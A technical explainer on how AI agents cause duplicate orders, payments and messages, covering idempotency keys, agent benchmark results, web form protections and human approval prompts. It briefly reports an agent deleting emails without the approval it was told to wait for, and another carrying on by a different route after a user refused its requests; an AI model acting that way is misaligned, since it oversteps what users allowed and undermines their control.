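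Other services follow similar procedures, but there is no official standard yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current draft, dated 22 October 2026, expires on 25 April 2027. An IETF working group has adopted it, but the wording on how a service should answer a repeat of a completed request is still open for discussion.

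The draft assigns an error code to each way of misusing a key: 400 if a required key is missing, 409 if the first request is still running, and 422 if the content has changed. It also lists services that already use keys. Stripe and Adyen call the field "Idempotency-Key", PayPal calls it "PayPal-Request-Id", and Square puts it in the body of the request.

A general-purpose client can't assume that an unfamiliar service will use a key. In LIMBO, for example, the posting tool accepts a key for all four social media platforms, but only Mastodon uses it, so sending a key with a LinkedIn post doesn't protect against duplicates.

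### Why a key works when the first request is late

According to Proposition 2 in Li, an agent can achieve exactly-once execution by resending its request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeated requests, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. This works whether the service never executed the first request, executed all or part of it, will execute it later, or received it twice.

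The request takes effect exactly once. At most one copy has an effect because every copy carries the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement.

In the earlier example of a late commit, the agent reordered the lamp after 60 seconds and the original order took effect after 90. If both orders carry the same key, the shop records the reorder at 60 seconds. When the original gets through, the shop finds that its key has already been used and records nothing. If the original had got through at 50 seconds, the shop would have recorded it and ignored the reorder. The agent still can't tell a lost order from a pending one, but resending is now right in both cases.

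Whether an idempotency key prevents a duplicate depends on how the service handles it. If two copies of an order arrive at the same moment and the service looks up the key for both before saving it for either, it finds no match and executes both. To prevent this, the service has to check for the key and save it in one indivisible step, for example with a database rule that rejects a second entry with the same key. *Agent Mesh* describes a platform that uses such a rule to keep its own repair actions from running twice.

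The agent also has to receive an acknowledgement eventually. Version 1 of Stripe's interface doesn't guarantee this after a 500 error, because repeated requests return the same error. The "at most once" half of the proof still holds, but the agent has to look up the charge to learn whether it happened.

Keys also expire, after which a service treats a request with the same key as new. Nuvei's *Idempotency support* gives a period of 15 minutes, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives 30 minutes. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its interface and recognizes a repeat for 30 days in version 2.

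Li's most delayed requests, which take up to two hours, would outlast the shorter key retention periods. Suppose an order sent at 12:00 gets stuck in a queue in front of the service, and the agent resends it at 12:01. The service carries out the second copy and deletes the key at 12:16. When the first copy leaves the queue at 14:00, the service carries it out too.

A service therefore has to keep each key for longer than any request can remain pending. An agent that wants to wait before checking has to know the same limit. But a service can easily store a key for a day, while an agent that waits for a day delays its task.

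An agent that resumes an old task can run into the same problem. If it sent a payment on Friday and a person restarts it on Monday, a 24-hour key may no longer prevent a duplicate payment. Stripe advises against retrying an unresolved request after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. The developer should look up the outcome, and ask Stripe support if that doesn't settle it.

### What happened when every action accepted a key

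Li also tested a version of LIMBO in which every non-idempotent action accepts a key. One sentence in each tool's description explained the key, and nothing else changed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate. In the last column, the agents also had Li's guard, the wrapper from the previous section that attaches keys automatically.

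| Fault | Ordinary tools | Key on every non-idempotent action | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Keys helped most with late commits and redelivery, the two faults that checking can't resolve. With keys and the guard together, 99% of episodes ended in exactly-once success. Li also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the simple loop and the three command-line agents. Its duplicate rate was 35% to 37% with ordinary tools and 0% in all four setups once every action accepted a key.

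Keys also saved time. When requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to take effect, agents with keys achieved exactly-once success in 92% of episodes and needed an average of 0.9 simulated minutes. The wrapper that waited an hour before checking took far longer and succeeded less often.

The agents may use keys less reliably in everyday work. The tasks still asked for each action to happen exactly once, and Li didn't repeat this experiment without that request. But in the ordinary version of LIMBO, frontier models attached keys just as often wherever a tool accepted one, without being told to.

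In one of Li's published traces, Claude Opus 5.5 announces a software release on Mastodon, and the request times out although the post has gone up. Claude immediately posts again with the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", without checking whether the first post went up, and only one post appears. Without a key, the same retry would have been a serious mistake.

Li traced the remaining late-commit duplicates to requests whose keys didn't match. Agents that reused the original key repeated 432 requests without causing a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and about 38 of the repeats (68%) caused a duplicate. In the last two cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries caused a duplicate.

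A key added only after a timeout comes too late, because the original request has no key for the service to compare it with. Adding "-retry1" to the key on a second attempt defeats the key's purpose, which is to show that both attempts are the same order. An agent might add the suffix because giving each attempt its own label looks like good record-keeping.

The guard was meant to supply missing keys, but 7% of late-commit episodes with the guard still contained a duplicate, probably because the guard attached its own key to the first attempt and the model then supplied a different one for the retry. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies.

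### Why agents break keys that ordinary programs keep

An ordinary program that charges a card creates the key once, stores it in a variable, and sends the same request in a loop until it succeeds. When an agent retries, the model writes the request again, so it has to copy the earlier key exactly from its history and leave the rest of the request unchanged. If the harness has replaced that part of the history with a summary, the key may be gone.

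Stripe's client libraries can generate idempotency keys and reuse them for their own automatic retries. But if an application retries in a separate call or after a restart, Stripe expects it to store the key and supply it again. Each time a model calls a payment tool, the tool usually makes a separate call to the library, so the automatic keys don't protect against repeats by the model.

The developer of an ordinary program also knows in advance where the code will charge a card, and can add the key there. *Agent Mesh* points out that an agent may choose its operations only while it is running, so there may be no line of code where a developer could have added a key.

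One way around this is to calculate the key from the request, so that the same request always produces the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives this formula:

key = hash(agent, action, content, time bucket)

A hash turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and two different inputs almost never share one. The time bucket is the current time rounded down, for example to the minute. It lets the agent place the same order again next week without the service treating it as a repeat.

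With one-minute buckets, a request sent at 12:00:55 falls in the 12:00 bucket, but a retry at 12:01:05 falls in the 12:01 bucket and gets a new key, so the service may carry out both. Suppose instead that a customer wants two identical lamps as separate orders, and the agent places them at 12:00:10 and 12:00:40. Both orders get the same key, so the service returns the first order's saved response for the second. The agent sees two successes, although only one lamp will arrive.

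Widening the buckets lets fewer retries through as duplicates but blocks more genuine second orders. If the first request can fall anywhere in a bucket of width *w*, a retry *d* seconds later gets a new key with probability *d*/*w*, or always if *d* is at least *w*. For a ten-second delay, that probability is 1 in 6 with one-minute buckets and 1 in 360 with one-hour buckets. But with one-hour buckets, a second lamp that the customer orders ten minutes after the first has a 5 in 6 chance of being lost. The formula can't distinguish a retry from a second purchase because both can come the same length of time after the first request.

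Mansoor and colleagues avoid the first problem within their wrapper, which takes the key as an input and uses it for every attempt. The problem returns if something recalculates the key, such as a second tool call by the model or a restarted process. A replacement process may also have a different agent identifier, which would change the key even within the same minute.

Including the content in the hash causes trouble too, because a model may change its wording when it retries. Suppose an agent emails a customer that "Version 2.1 is out", gets a timeout, and writes "Version 2.1 is now available" on the retry. The hashes differ, so the mail service sends both emails.

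If the agent keeps the old key but rewords the email, a service that follows Stripe's rules or the IETF draft rejects the second request because its content has changed. This prevents a duplicate, but the error message may lead the agent to create one. In the draft's example, the message is that a key must not be reused for different content. A model that treats this as a formatting problem would generate a new key and send the email again. Stripe allows a new key for a changed request only after the client has confirmed that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running.

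### One key for one intention

An idempotency key must identify one intention, such as this customer's wish for one lamp. Neither the time nor the wording of a request can reliably do this, because both can change between attempts at the same intention and can match for two different ones. The harness should therefore choose the key before the first attempt and save it with the complete request. On a retry, it should resend the saved request, not a new version from the model.

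What an idempotency key should contain depends on whether the system stores the key or recalculates it for each attempt. Stripe suggests random identifiers, which work well if software creates the key once and stores it. Cloudflare's *Actions*, which documents a harness from the internet infrastructure company, tells developers never to use a random value, a timestamp or a request identifier. In Cloudflare's system, a function calculates the key from the request each time, so a random value would make every retry look new. Cloudflare recommends using something that already identifies the task, such as an order number.

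An identifier of this kind can also help when a task is delivered twice and starts two runs. Random keys would differ between the runs, but if both runs derive the key from the incoming message's identifier, they get the same one. Stripe similarly suggests using a shopping cart's number to protect against double submissions.

The harness still has to decide whether a new tool call is a retry or a new action. This is easy if the two calls are identical and the first has no known outcome. If the model has reworded an email, comparing the text won't show whether the second call is a retry.

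In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) let each tool's description name the fields that form the key. For an email, a developer could choose the recipient and the subject of the announcement but leave out the text. A reworded email would then get the same key as the original. So would a legitimate second email to the same person about the same announcement, so the developer has to know how people use the tool.

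Numbering the intended actions is more reliable. If a customer asks for two lamps in separate orders, the harness can list them as items 1 and 2 before the agent orders anything, and the model must then name the item it is working on. A retry of item 1 keeps the same key even if the model words it differently, and item 2 gets its own key. But if the agent misreads the request and lists the same lamp twice, the service will accept both orders.

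Claude's Mastodon key was meaningful, which makes it easy to reconstruct if the history is lost, but also easy to guess. Jena and colleagues warn that attackers who work out another client's key may be able to retrieve that client's saved response. They recommend that the service combine each key with something only the service knows about the client. Stripe advises against putting personal details such as email addresses in keys, which a model might well do if it makes up its own.

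### What a key doesn't tell the agent

A system can prevent a duplicate action without finding out what happened to the first attempt. Xu tested these two abilities separately with a runtime that records each action before sending it, gives it a fixed identifier (the key), and looks up the result after a crash. The simulated service that receives the actions carries out only one action per key. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through this runtime and three simpler versions, interrupting the actions in various ways.

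In 200 trials where a crash or replay could have caused a duplicate, the full runtime repeated no actions, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. In a follow-up with lost or delayed responses, the full runtime again repeated none, while the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 were all guarded actions, and the service rejected their repeats because the record had already changed.

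Xu then disabled only the lookup that runs after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the process crashed after the action and before recording it, the runtime couldn't establish whether the action had taken effect. With the lookup enabled, it could do so in all 100.

This is consistent with Li's proof that keys are enough, because the two runtimes behave differently after a failure. Under Li's policy, the agent resends the request with the same key and learns the outcome from the response. Xu's runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it, so it can't find out the outcome without a lookup. A key makes resending safe, but the agent or runtime still has to resend the request or look up the result.

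Xu's experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent rewords an action. The key is a hash of the action's identifier and its content, and every version of the runtime received the same recorded responses. A live model that rewrote its email after a crash would have changed the content and therefore the key. The trials also reuse 24 constructed cases, so 0 out of 200 is weaker evidence than it would be from 200 independent cases.

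On a Windows computer, the full runtime handled 3 actions per second, compared with 21 for the simplest version. Not all of the slowdown comes from keys, because the runtime also checks permissions and keeps tamper-evident records. A simpler version with a permanent log but no keys already ran at about half the speed of the simplest. The delay would hardly matter for many agents, since the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer on Windows, much less than a model typically needs to choose its next step. At the 95th percentile, though, the difference was 1.3 seconds.

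The full runtime could also get stuck when its own storage failed. It doesn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and in 75 of 100 trials with a simulated storage error, it left the action unresolved. In at least 25 trials, the service had carried out the action exactly once, but the runtime still didn't mark it complete. Xu thinks developers should choose openly between stopping when evidence is missing and continuing with less certainty.

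### Support in current agent software

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP tool can carry a hint that it is idempotent, but Li points out that this is only advice to the client. A harness can use the hint to identify an "upsert" as safe to repeat. The hint doesn't help with an email tool, which can't accurately be marked idempotent unless it also accepts a key.

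In March 2026, MarlzRana (2026) noted in *wip*, a proposed change to the Model Context Protocol's Python library, that there was no standard way to give a tool an idempotency key. The change would have added a key field to tool calls so that a client could retry after a timeout, but the proposal was closed without being merged. The schema in the latest version of the specification, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lists the fields common to all requests, including the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but no idempotency key. Each request has an identifier for matching the response to it, but a retry counts as a new request.

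Two changes in the July version make keys more important. The first is that any request can now go to any copy of a server. If an agent's first attempt reaches one copy and its retry reaches another, the second copy can recognize the repeat only if both share their record of keys. A reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation stores these records in a shared database, under a combination of the owner, the tool and the key the caller supplied.

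The second change affects tools that need more information partway through a call. As TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* explains, the tool now returns a request for input, and the client sends the original call again with the answers attached. Repeated calls are therefore part of normal operation. A tool that charges a card before asking for the delivery address could charge it again on the second call. TinyFish also quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

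Cloudflare puts protection against duplicates in the harness. Before carrying out an action with a key, the harness writes a "pending" entry in a permanent record, which Cloudflare calls an action ledger. After the action succeeds, the harness saves the result in the ledger and returns it for any repeat with the same key. If the developer doesn't define a key, the harness uses the identifier of the individual tool call, which catches repeats of that call but not a new call the model makes for the same action.

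The ledger is weaker than a key at the service because it records the action's status in the harness, not at the service. If an action times out (after 30 seconds by default), Cloudflare deletes the entry so that the agent can try again. But a payment service may already have made the charge or may still be processing it. The ledger would let the retry through, and the customer could pay twice.

A crash can have the same result. If the process stops during an action, the "pending" entry remains. Once the entry is more than five minutes old, another attempt runs the action again if the developer has defined a key. Cloudflare assumes from the key that repeating the action is safe. This is true if the action's code passes the key to a payment service that recognizes it. If the key exists only in the ledger, the assumption is wrong, and the developer should switch off the automatic rerun so that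 the harness reports the outcome as unknown instead.

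## What can a web page do when the agent can only click?

An agent that shops through a browser can't attach an idempotency key to its order. It can only fill in the form and click the button, and the browser builds the request from the shop's page. Protection against a second order therefore has to come from the page or the server. Developers designed the usual protections for people, who often double-click within a fraction of a second, and some of these protections do little to stop an agent that clicks again nine seconds later.

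### Why the browser lets a second click through

Under the HTTP standard, the IETF's *RFC 9110* (2022), a client such as a browser should not automatically resend a non-idempotent request, such as the POST that places an order, unless it knows that a repeat is harmless or can tell that the first request never took effect. A proxy must never resend one automatically. But some clients may resend a POST if the connection closes before any of the response arrives, even though the server may have processed the request and only its acknowledgement was lost.

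These rules don't cover an agent's second click. In *Retrying HTTP Requests*, an expired IETF proposal, Nottingham (2016) distinguishes automatic retries from "user retries", such as pressing "reload" or pressing a form button twice while it is still on screen. An agent's click can look the same to the browser as a person's. For example, the harness in *SEAM* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, turns each click into a real mouse event at a point on the screen. Nottingham concludes that websites can't rely on HTTP's rules to prevent repeated requests and have to detect both kinds of retry themselves.

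Browsers could block repeated form submissions, but by default they don't. bram.us' *preventing double form submissions* (2020) describes two possible changes, either a setting that blocks repeats on a particular form or a default block on every form that developers could switch off. The idea drew little response, and the blog's author came to doubt the default block because browsers have allowed repeats for so long.

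If an agent clicks the order button again before the first response arrives, the browser stops waiting for that response and waits for the second. It can't withdraw a request that has already reached the shop, so the shop may record two orders. The agent may not notice the duplicate because it sees only one confirmation page.

### Disabling the button

The simplest protection is a script that runs when the agent clicks "Place order". It lets the browser send the form, then disables the button so that further clicks do nothing, and shows a message or spinner.

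Baymard's *Users Continue to Double-Click Online*, an article on shop design, recommends disabling the button as soon as it is clicked and showing a spinner, so that customers know the site has registered their click. The spinner may matter even more for an agent, since an unchanged screen leads it to click again.

The page has to keep the button disabled until the response arrives. Sample code for login pages in Auth0's *Debounce Support in New Universal Login Page Template* re-enables the button after three seconds. That is long enough to block a person's double-click, but an agent may take longer than that to decide to click again. Bristol City Council's *buttons and styled links* instead has the button stay disabled until the action is complete.

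If the response never arrives, the button stays disabled, even when the order never reached the shop. The agent will probably then reload the page, which brings back a working button. Disabling the button also depends on the page's script, and a simple form can often be sent before its script has loaded. In the tests by Kara and colleagues, some scripts arrived ten seconds late.

### Ignoring a quick second click

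A page can also leave the button enabled and ignore a second click that comes too soon. According to *Button*, a page of the design system for British government websites, some people double-click because they have used operating systems that require it, some because they get no feedback on a slow connection, and some because they have hand tremors. The team behind GOV.UK Notify, a government messaging service, found that some people received invitations twice because the sender had double-clicked "send".

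The design system therefore has an optional setting that ignores the second click. After the first click, a script cancels any other click on the button for one second. Hackney Council's *src/helpers/debounce* documents a similar script, also with a default of one second.

One second is much shorter than the usual gap between an agent's clicks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical harness takes another two to three seconds after the action to return the next screenshot. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds and 56 steps per task, or about 8.8 seconds per step.

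Suppose that agent clicks "Pay" at every step on a page that takes 30 seconds to respond. It clicks at 0, 8.8, 17.6 and 26.4 seconds, and a guard that blocks repeat clicks for one second lets all four through. With the same guard, a person who clicks twice within 0.3 seconds sends one payment.

The steps take this long because a single click can involve several models. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of why these agents are slow, describes an agent called S2 in which one model plans the step and another finds the right point on the screen. After the click, a third model call checks the new screenshot to see whether the action worked.

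A longer window would catch more second clicks, but no single length suits every agent. Su and colleagues found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. A faster harness doesn't necessarily lead to a faster second click. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, often before the application has had time to respond. In one example, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog that was missing from the first screenshot. It took no other action, and the dialog appeared in its next screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

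A one-second guard can still help if an agent double-clicks where a single click would do, or if its model requests several clicks in one response. It also does little harm when an agent misses the button, since a missed click doesn't start the timer. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent submitting a paper review kept missing the "Write Review" button until it corrected its coordinates. A guard on that button wouldn't have blocked the successful click.

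An agent in the same study, given better tools, filled in and submitted the review mostly by running JavaScript in the browser tab. Such code can submit a form without clicking its button, and then a guard that responds to clicks never runs. Only the server receives every submission, however the agent makes it.

### A one-time token in the form

A server can recognize a repeated submission if it puts a hidden one-time token in the form:

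1. When the agent opens the checkout page, the server creates a random token, saves it as unused and includes it in the form.
2. When the agent clicks "Place order", the browser sends the token with the address and payment details.
3. The server marks the token as used and records the order in one indivisible step.
4. If the same token arrives again, the server records nothing new and shows the confirmation for the first order.

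The token works like an idempotency key that the shop supplies. The model doesn't have to store or copy the token, so it can't lose it in a summary or add "-retry1" to it. The server can recognize a repeat click after any delay, provided it keeps a record of used tokens.

Many forms already contain a hidden security token that proves the request came from the site's own page. This token often stays valid for a whole session, so it doesn't prevent duplicate submissions unless the server accepts each token only once.

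A one-time token identifies a copy of the form, so the server can't use it to tell that the customer wants only one lamp. If the agent opens the checkout page again, the server issues a new token and treats the next order as new. The same happens if the agent goes back and the browser fetches the form again. If the browser instead restores the old page from memory, the form still contains the used token, and the server catches the repeat.

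### Redirecting after the order

If a shop sends the confirmation page as its direct response to the order, the browser has to repeat the POST to reload that page. A technique called Post/Redirect/Get avoids this:

1. The browser sends the order as a POST.
2. The shop records the order and responds with the code 303 and the address of a confirmation page.
3. The browser fetches that page with a GET.
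4. If the agent reloads the page, the browser repeats only the GET.

*303 See Other*, an explanation of the status code, calls this redirect "extremely common practice" and notes that it also avoids a prompt to resubmit the form when someone uses the back button. The redirect works only if opening the confirmation page doesn't itself place an order. IETF rules require site owners to block such actions on GET requests, but Nottingham reports that GET requests have side effects on many sites.

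Post/Redirect/Get does little to prevent duplicate orders while an agent is still waiting, because the redirect arrives only after the shop has processed the order. If the agent reloads the page before then, some browsers send the order again. Others reload the checkout form, and the agent may fill it in again.

The redirect also doesn't help if the shop records the order but returns a 500 error instead. A one-time token would still prevent a duplicate when the agent reloads the error page, because the browser resends the original form, including the used token.

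### One basket, one order

The server can recognize a duplicate order sent from a new form only if something stays the same between forms. A shop can number each basket and have its database accept only one order per number. If the agent goes back and fills in the form again, or opens the checkout in a new tab of the same browser, it normally still has the same basket. The database then rejects the second order, and the shop can show the first one instead.

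But shops usually empty the basket after an order. An agent that returns in a new tab and finds the basket empty may conclude that the site lost the lamp, and add another. The new basket has a new number, so the rule doesn't apply. A message beside the empty basket, with a link to the latest order, would make this mistake less likely.

A rule based on content can catch the refilled basket as well. For each new order, the server checks whether the same customer has ordered the same items to the same address within, say, the last ten minutes. The check should include orders that the server is still processing, because it could otherwise miss an order that commits late, just as an agent's lookup does.

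Content rules also work for forms that have no basket. A service that sends invitations could allow only one open invitation per email address, and a help desk could check for a recent ticket from the same customer with the same subject.

The table compares the techniques when the agent tries again after nine seconds and the first order has gone through or is about to. The studies of clicking agents didn't test these protections, so the answers are inferences from how each technique works. "Reloads" means reloading the page the shop returned after the order.

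| Technique | Clicks again on the same page | Reloads | Goes back and refills the form | Starts afresh in a new tab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button disabled until the response | Prevents a duplicate | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Second click ignored for one second | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| One-time token | Prevents a duplicate | Prevents a duplicate | No protection if the form is fresh | No protection |
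| Post/Redirect/Get | No protection | Prevents a duplicate if the redirect arrived | No protection | No protection |
| One order per basket | Prevents a duplicate | Prevents a duplicate | Prevents a duplicate if the basket is the same | Prevents a duplicate if the basket is the same |
| Rule based on content | Prevents a duplicate | Prevents a duplicate | Prevents a duplicate if the details match | Prevents a duplicate if the details match |

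A capable agent may be more likely than a weak one to end up in the last two columns. A weak agent that keeps clicking stays on one page, where a token is enough to prevent duplicates. An agent that sees its click fail and looks for another way to finish the task is more likely to reopen the form, which gives it a new token.

### Which signals reach the agent

An agent that knows its order is still in progress has less reason to try again. Whether it finds out depends on what the harness passes to the model. In *SEAM*, most agents received a screenshot with numbered tags, the page's address and a list of the tagged elements. The list included only controls such as buttons and links, so ordinary text reached the model only through the screenshot. Two agents trained to click at screen coordinates received a plain screenshot.

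A page can signal that it is busy through its appearance or its code. *Button* marks a disabled button with two attributes. The "disabled" attribute makes the browser block clicks, while "aria-disabled" only informs screen readers and similar software. A third attribute, "aria-busy", marks part of a page that is still updating.

| Signal | Agent that reads screenshots | Agent that reads page structure | Does it block the click? |
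|---|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | Sees it if the button looks different | Sees it if the harness includes it | Yes |
| "aria-disabled" | Sees nothing unless the page also changes the button's look | Sees it if the harness includes it | No |
| "aria-busy" | Sees nothing unless the page also shows a message or spinner | Sees it if the harness includes it | No |
| Spinner | Sees a still image of it | Sees it if it has a text label | No |
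| Button text changed to "Placing your order" | Sees it | Sees it if the harness lists the button | No |

Changing the button's text is probably the most dependable signal, since the new text appears in a screenshot and usually in a list of controls. A spinner is weaker because a screenshot doesn't show that it is moving. Disabling the button can also cause trouble, because some harnesses leave disabled controls off their lists, and an agent that finds no "Place order" button may look for another way to order.

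A visible signal can also help software that controls when the agent checks the page. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen continuously and restarts the agent when the page seems ready. They trained it to detect whether a page is still loading, because a page can pause partway through and look finished. On 100 OSWorld tasks, it cut the time spent on everything except the agent's reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate. If a shop's page doesn't change while it records an order, a model like this has little visible evidence that the page is still busy, and may restart the agent too early.

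The confirmation should also stay on the page. A message that lasts four seconds may appear and disappear between two screenshots. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, the review site changed the reviewed paper's entry in a list to "Review Submitted". An agent that missed the first response could still find that entry later.

### When the customer really wants a second lamp

The rules that catch the most duplicates also stop the most genuine orders. A rule that blocks identical orders placed within ten minutes will stop a retry, but it will also stop a customer who orders a second lamp five minutes later for another desk. A key calculated from the request has the same problem.

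Comparing content inside the page has the same weakness. A form script on a University of Bergen website compares each submission with the previous one but ignores attached files. It may therefore treat a corrected form as a repeat if the user changed only the attachment. Its developers accepted this limitation, partly because a form without a large file usually reaches the server before anyone can correct it.

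The agent's own software could suppress repeats instead, with a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents track recent actions and avoid repeated reloads or identical form submissions, as a defense against web pages that trap them in a loop. They warn that this can interfere with legitimate retries, and that small variations can get around it.

A common compromise is to warn about a possible duplicate order instead of blocking it. The shop holds the second order and shows a message such as "You ordered this lamp two minutes ago", with a link to the first order and a separate button for customers who want another lamp. An agent that was unsure about its first click can then see that the order went through.

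The details of the warning matter more for agents than for people. If the "Order another" button appears where "Place order" was, a model that keeps clicking the same point will confirm the duplicate. The shop should put the button somewhere else and accept the second order only from that button, so that resubmitting the old form brings up the warning again. The button's text should also make clear that clicking it places a second order, because an agent may treat "Continue" as the next step in buying the lamp it has already ordered.

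Shops also need to keep these warnings rare. *Button* advises using its red warning buttons very sparingly, and only for serious actions that a user can't easily undo, because otherwise they lose their effect. A duplicate-order message would probably lose its effect too if it appeared on every repeat purchase of printer paper, and an agent instructed to dismiss pop-ups might click through it the first time it appeared.

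## Does asking a person stop the second action?

An agent can ask a person for approval before it acts, or for help after an unclear outcome. Approval prompts are common, but in their usual form they do little to stop duplicates, because a second order for the lamp looks as reasonable as the first. Requests for help prevented more duplicates in LIMBO, but the agents rarely made them when they could use a lookup instead.

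### When computer-use agents ask for approval

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all advise developers to get a person's approval before an agent that controls a screen makes a payment. OpenAI's integration recipes list actions that need approval immediately before the agent takes them, even if the user has already asked for them. These include sending a message, submitting something on the user's behalf and confirming a payment. For some other actions, such as accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning, permission in the original request is enough. A shop's duplicate-order warning is a borderline case because the click that dismisses it may also place an order, which needs approval.

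Google builds part of this decision into its service. When the model proposes an action, the response can include the label "require_confirmation", which means the developer's program has to ask the user. Separate policies cover payments and messages, and developers can switch some policies off. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to fill in the whole form and stop just before the final click, such as "Confirm Purchase". After the user approves, the agent takes a new screenshot before it continues. That screenshot could prevent a duplicate if the first order's confirmation appears while the user is deciding about the second.

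Anthropic recommends asking a person to confirm financial transactions and other decisions with real consequences. Claude can return several actions at once, so the developer's program should check before each action, not once per batch.

Anthropic's browser agent asks less often. According to Anthropic's safety advice from July 2026, Claude screens its own actions by default and pauses only when something needs approval. An Anthropic permissions guide from around the same time describes another option, in which the user approves a plan and Claude works through it, asking again only before certain sensitive steps. The guide rules out purchases altogether. For actions it does allow, a repeated step could look like part of the approved plan, so Claude might not ask the user about it.

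A single approval can also cover two attempts if the agent operates the screen by writing code, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. A script might click "Place order", wait five seconds, and click again if no confirmation appears. A person who approves the whole script has approved both clicks. In its recipes, OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that the script calls, so that each risky action can trigger its own approval prompt.

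The recipes also include a warning that instructions to the model can't replace such controls. In February 2026, Summer Yue told the open-source agent OpenClaw to wait for approval before changing anything in an inbox, but it started deleting emails after a summary of its history left out that instruction (Willison, 2026).

### Why the second prompt looks like the first

Approval prompts mainly protect people from actions they don't want, so they may not stop a duplicate of an action the person did want. Suppose the agent asks at 14:02, "Place an order for one desk lamp?", and the customer approves. The agent clicks to place the order, but the page doesn't change, so it asks the same question at 14:03. The shop, lamp and price are all correct, and the customer may assume that the first answer didn't register and approve again.

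The sample code from Google and OpenAI wouldn't help this customer, because neither confirmation prompt includes a record of earlier attempts. Google's example displays only a short explanation of why the action needs confirmation. OpenAI's example prints the script and asks the user to type "yes". Both are minimal demonstrations that developers can extend.

Approval also can't stop duplicates that happen after the request leaves the agent. If a client library resends an approved payment, or a queue delivers it twice, the customer isn't asked to approve it again.

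### What the prompt would have to show

To recognise a possible duplicate, the person needs to know that the agent has already tried the same action, when it tried, and that nobody knows whether the attempt worked. The 14:03 prompt could read: "You approved this order at 14:02. The agent clicked 'Place order', but the shop hasn't confirmed it. The order may have gone through, and ordering again may buy a second lamp." The customer can then check for a confirmation email or a bank charge before answering.

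The buttons should be as specific as the message. "Approve" could mean that the customer wants to retry a failed order or that they want two lamps. Three separate buttons would remove that ambiguity: one to wait, one to retry because the first order definitely failed, and one to buy another lamp. The harness should fill in the details from its own record of attempts, since the model may have lost the first attempt in a summary.

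*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which each action looks acceptable but the combination isn't. In its user study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four approval screens. One listed earlier actions chronologically, and another arranged the same facts around their combined consequences. For the lamp, the second layout could show that approval may bring the total to two lamps, so the customer wouldn't have to work that out from a log.

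*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show how easily the user could recover from an action. It also reports that when one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on with a different approach. If a customer simply refuses the second lamp order, the agent might likewise go to another shop. OpenAI's recipes require the developer's program to tell the model what did and didn't run. After a possible duplicate, the program should also tell the model that the first order may still arrive.

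### Do people read the prompts?

Even a well-written prompt works only if the person reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

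In an Anthropic study reported by the developer site Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result, but one would expect fatigue to cause such a decline over a session.

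People also approve actions that go beyond what an agent should do. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on the group. People who had written their own permission rules had the highest rate, but they were asked only about actions their rules left open, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful.

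Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

None of these studies tested duplicates. A duplicate may be harder to catch than a dangerous command, since nothing in the request itself looks wrong. But a shopping agent may ask for approval only once or twice a day, so a customer could well notice two prompts for the same lamp a minute apart. A programmer on the fiftieth prompt of a session might miss the repeat.

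### Asking for help when the outcome is unclear

When the agent instead asks for help, it asks the person what happened to the first attempt. This gives the person a reason to investigate before the agent acts again.

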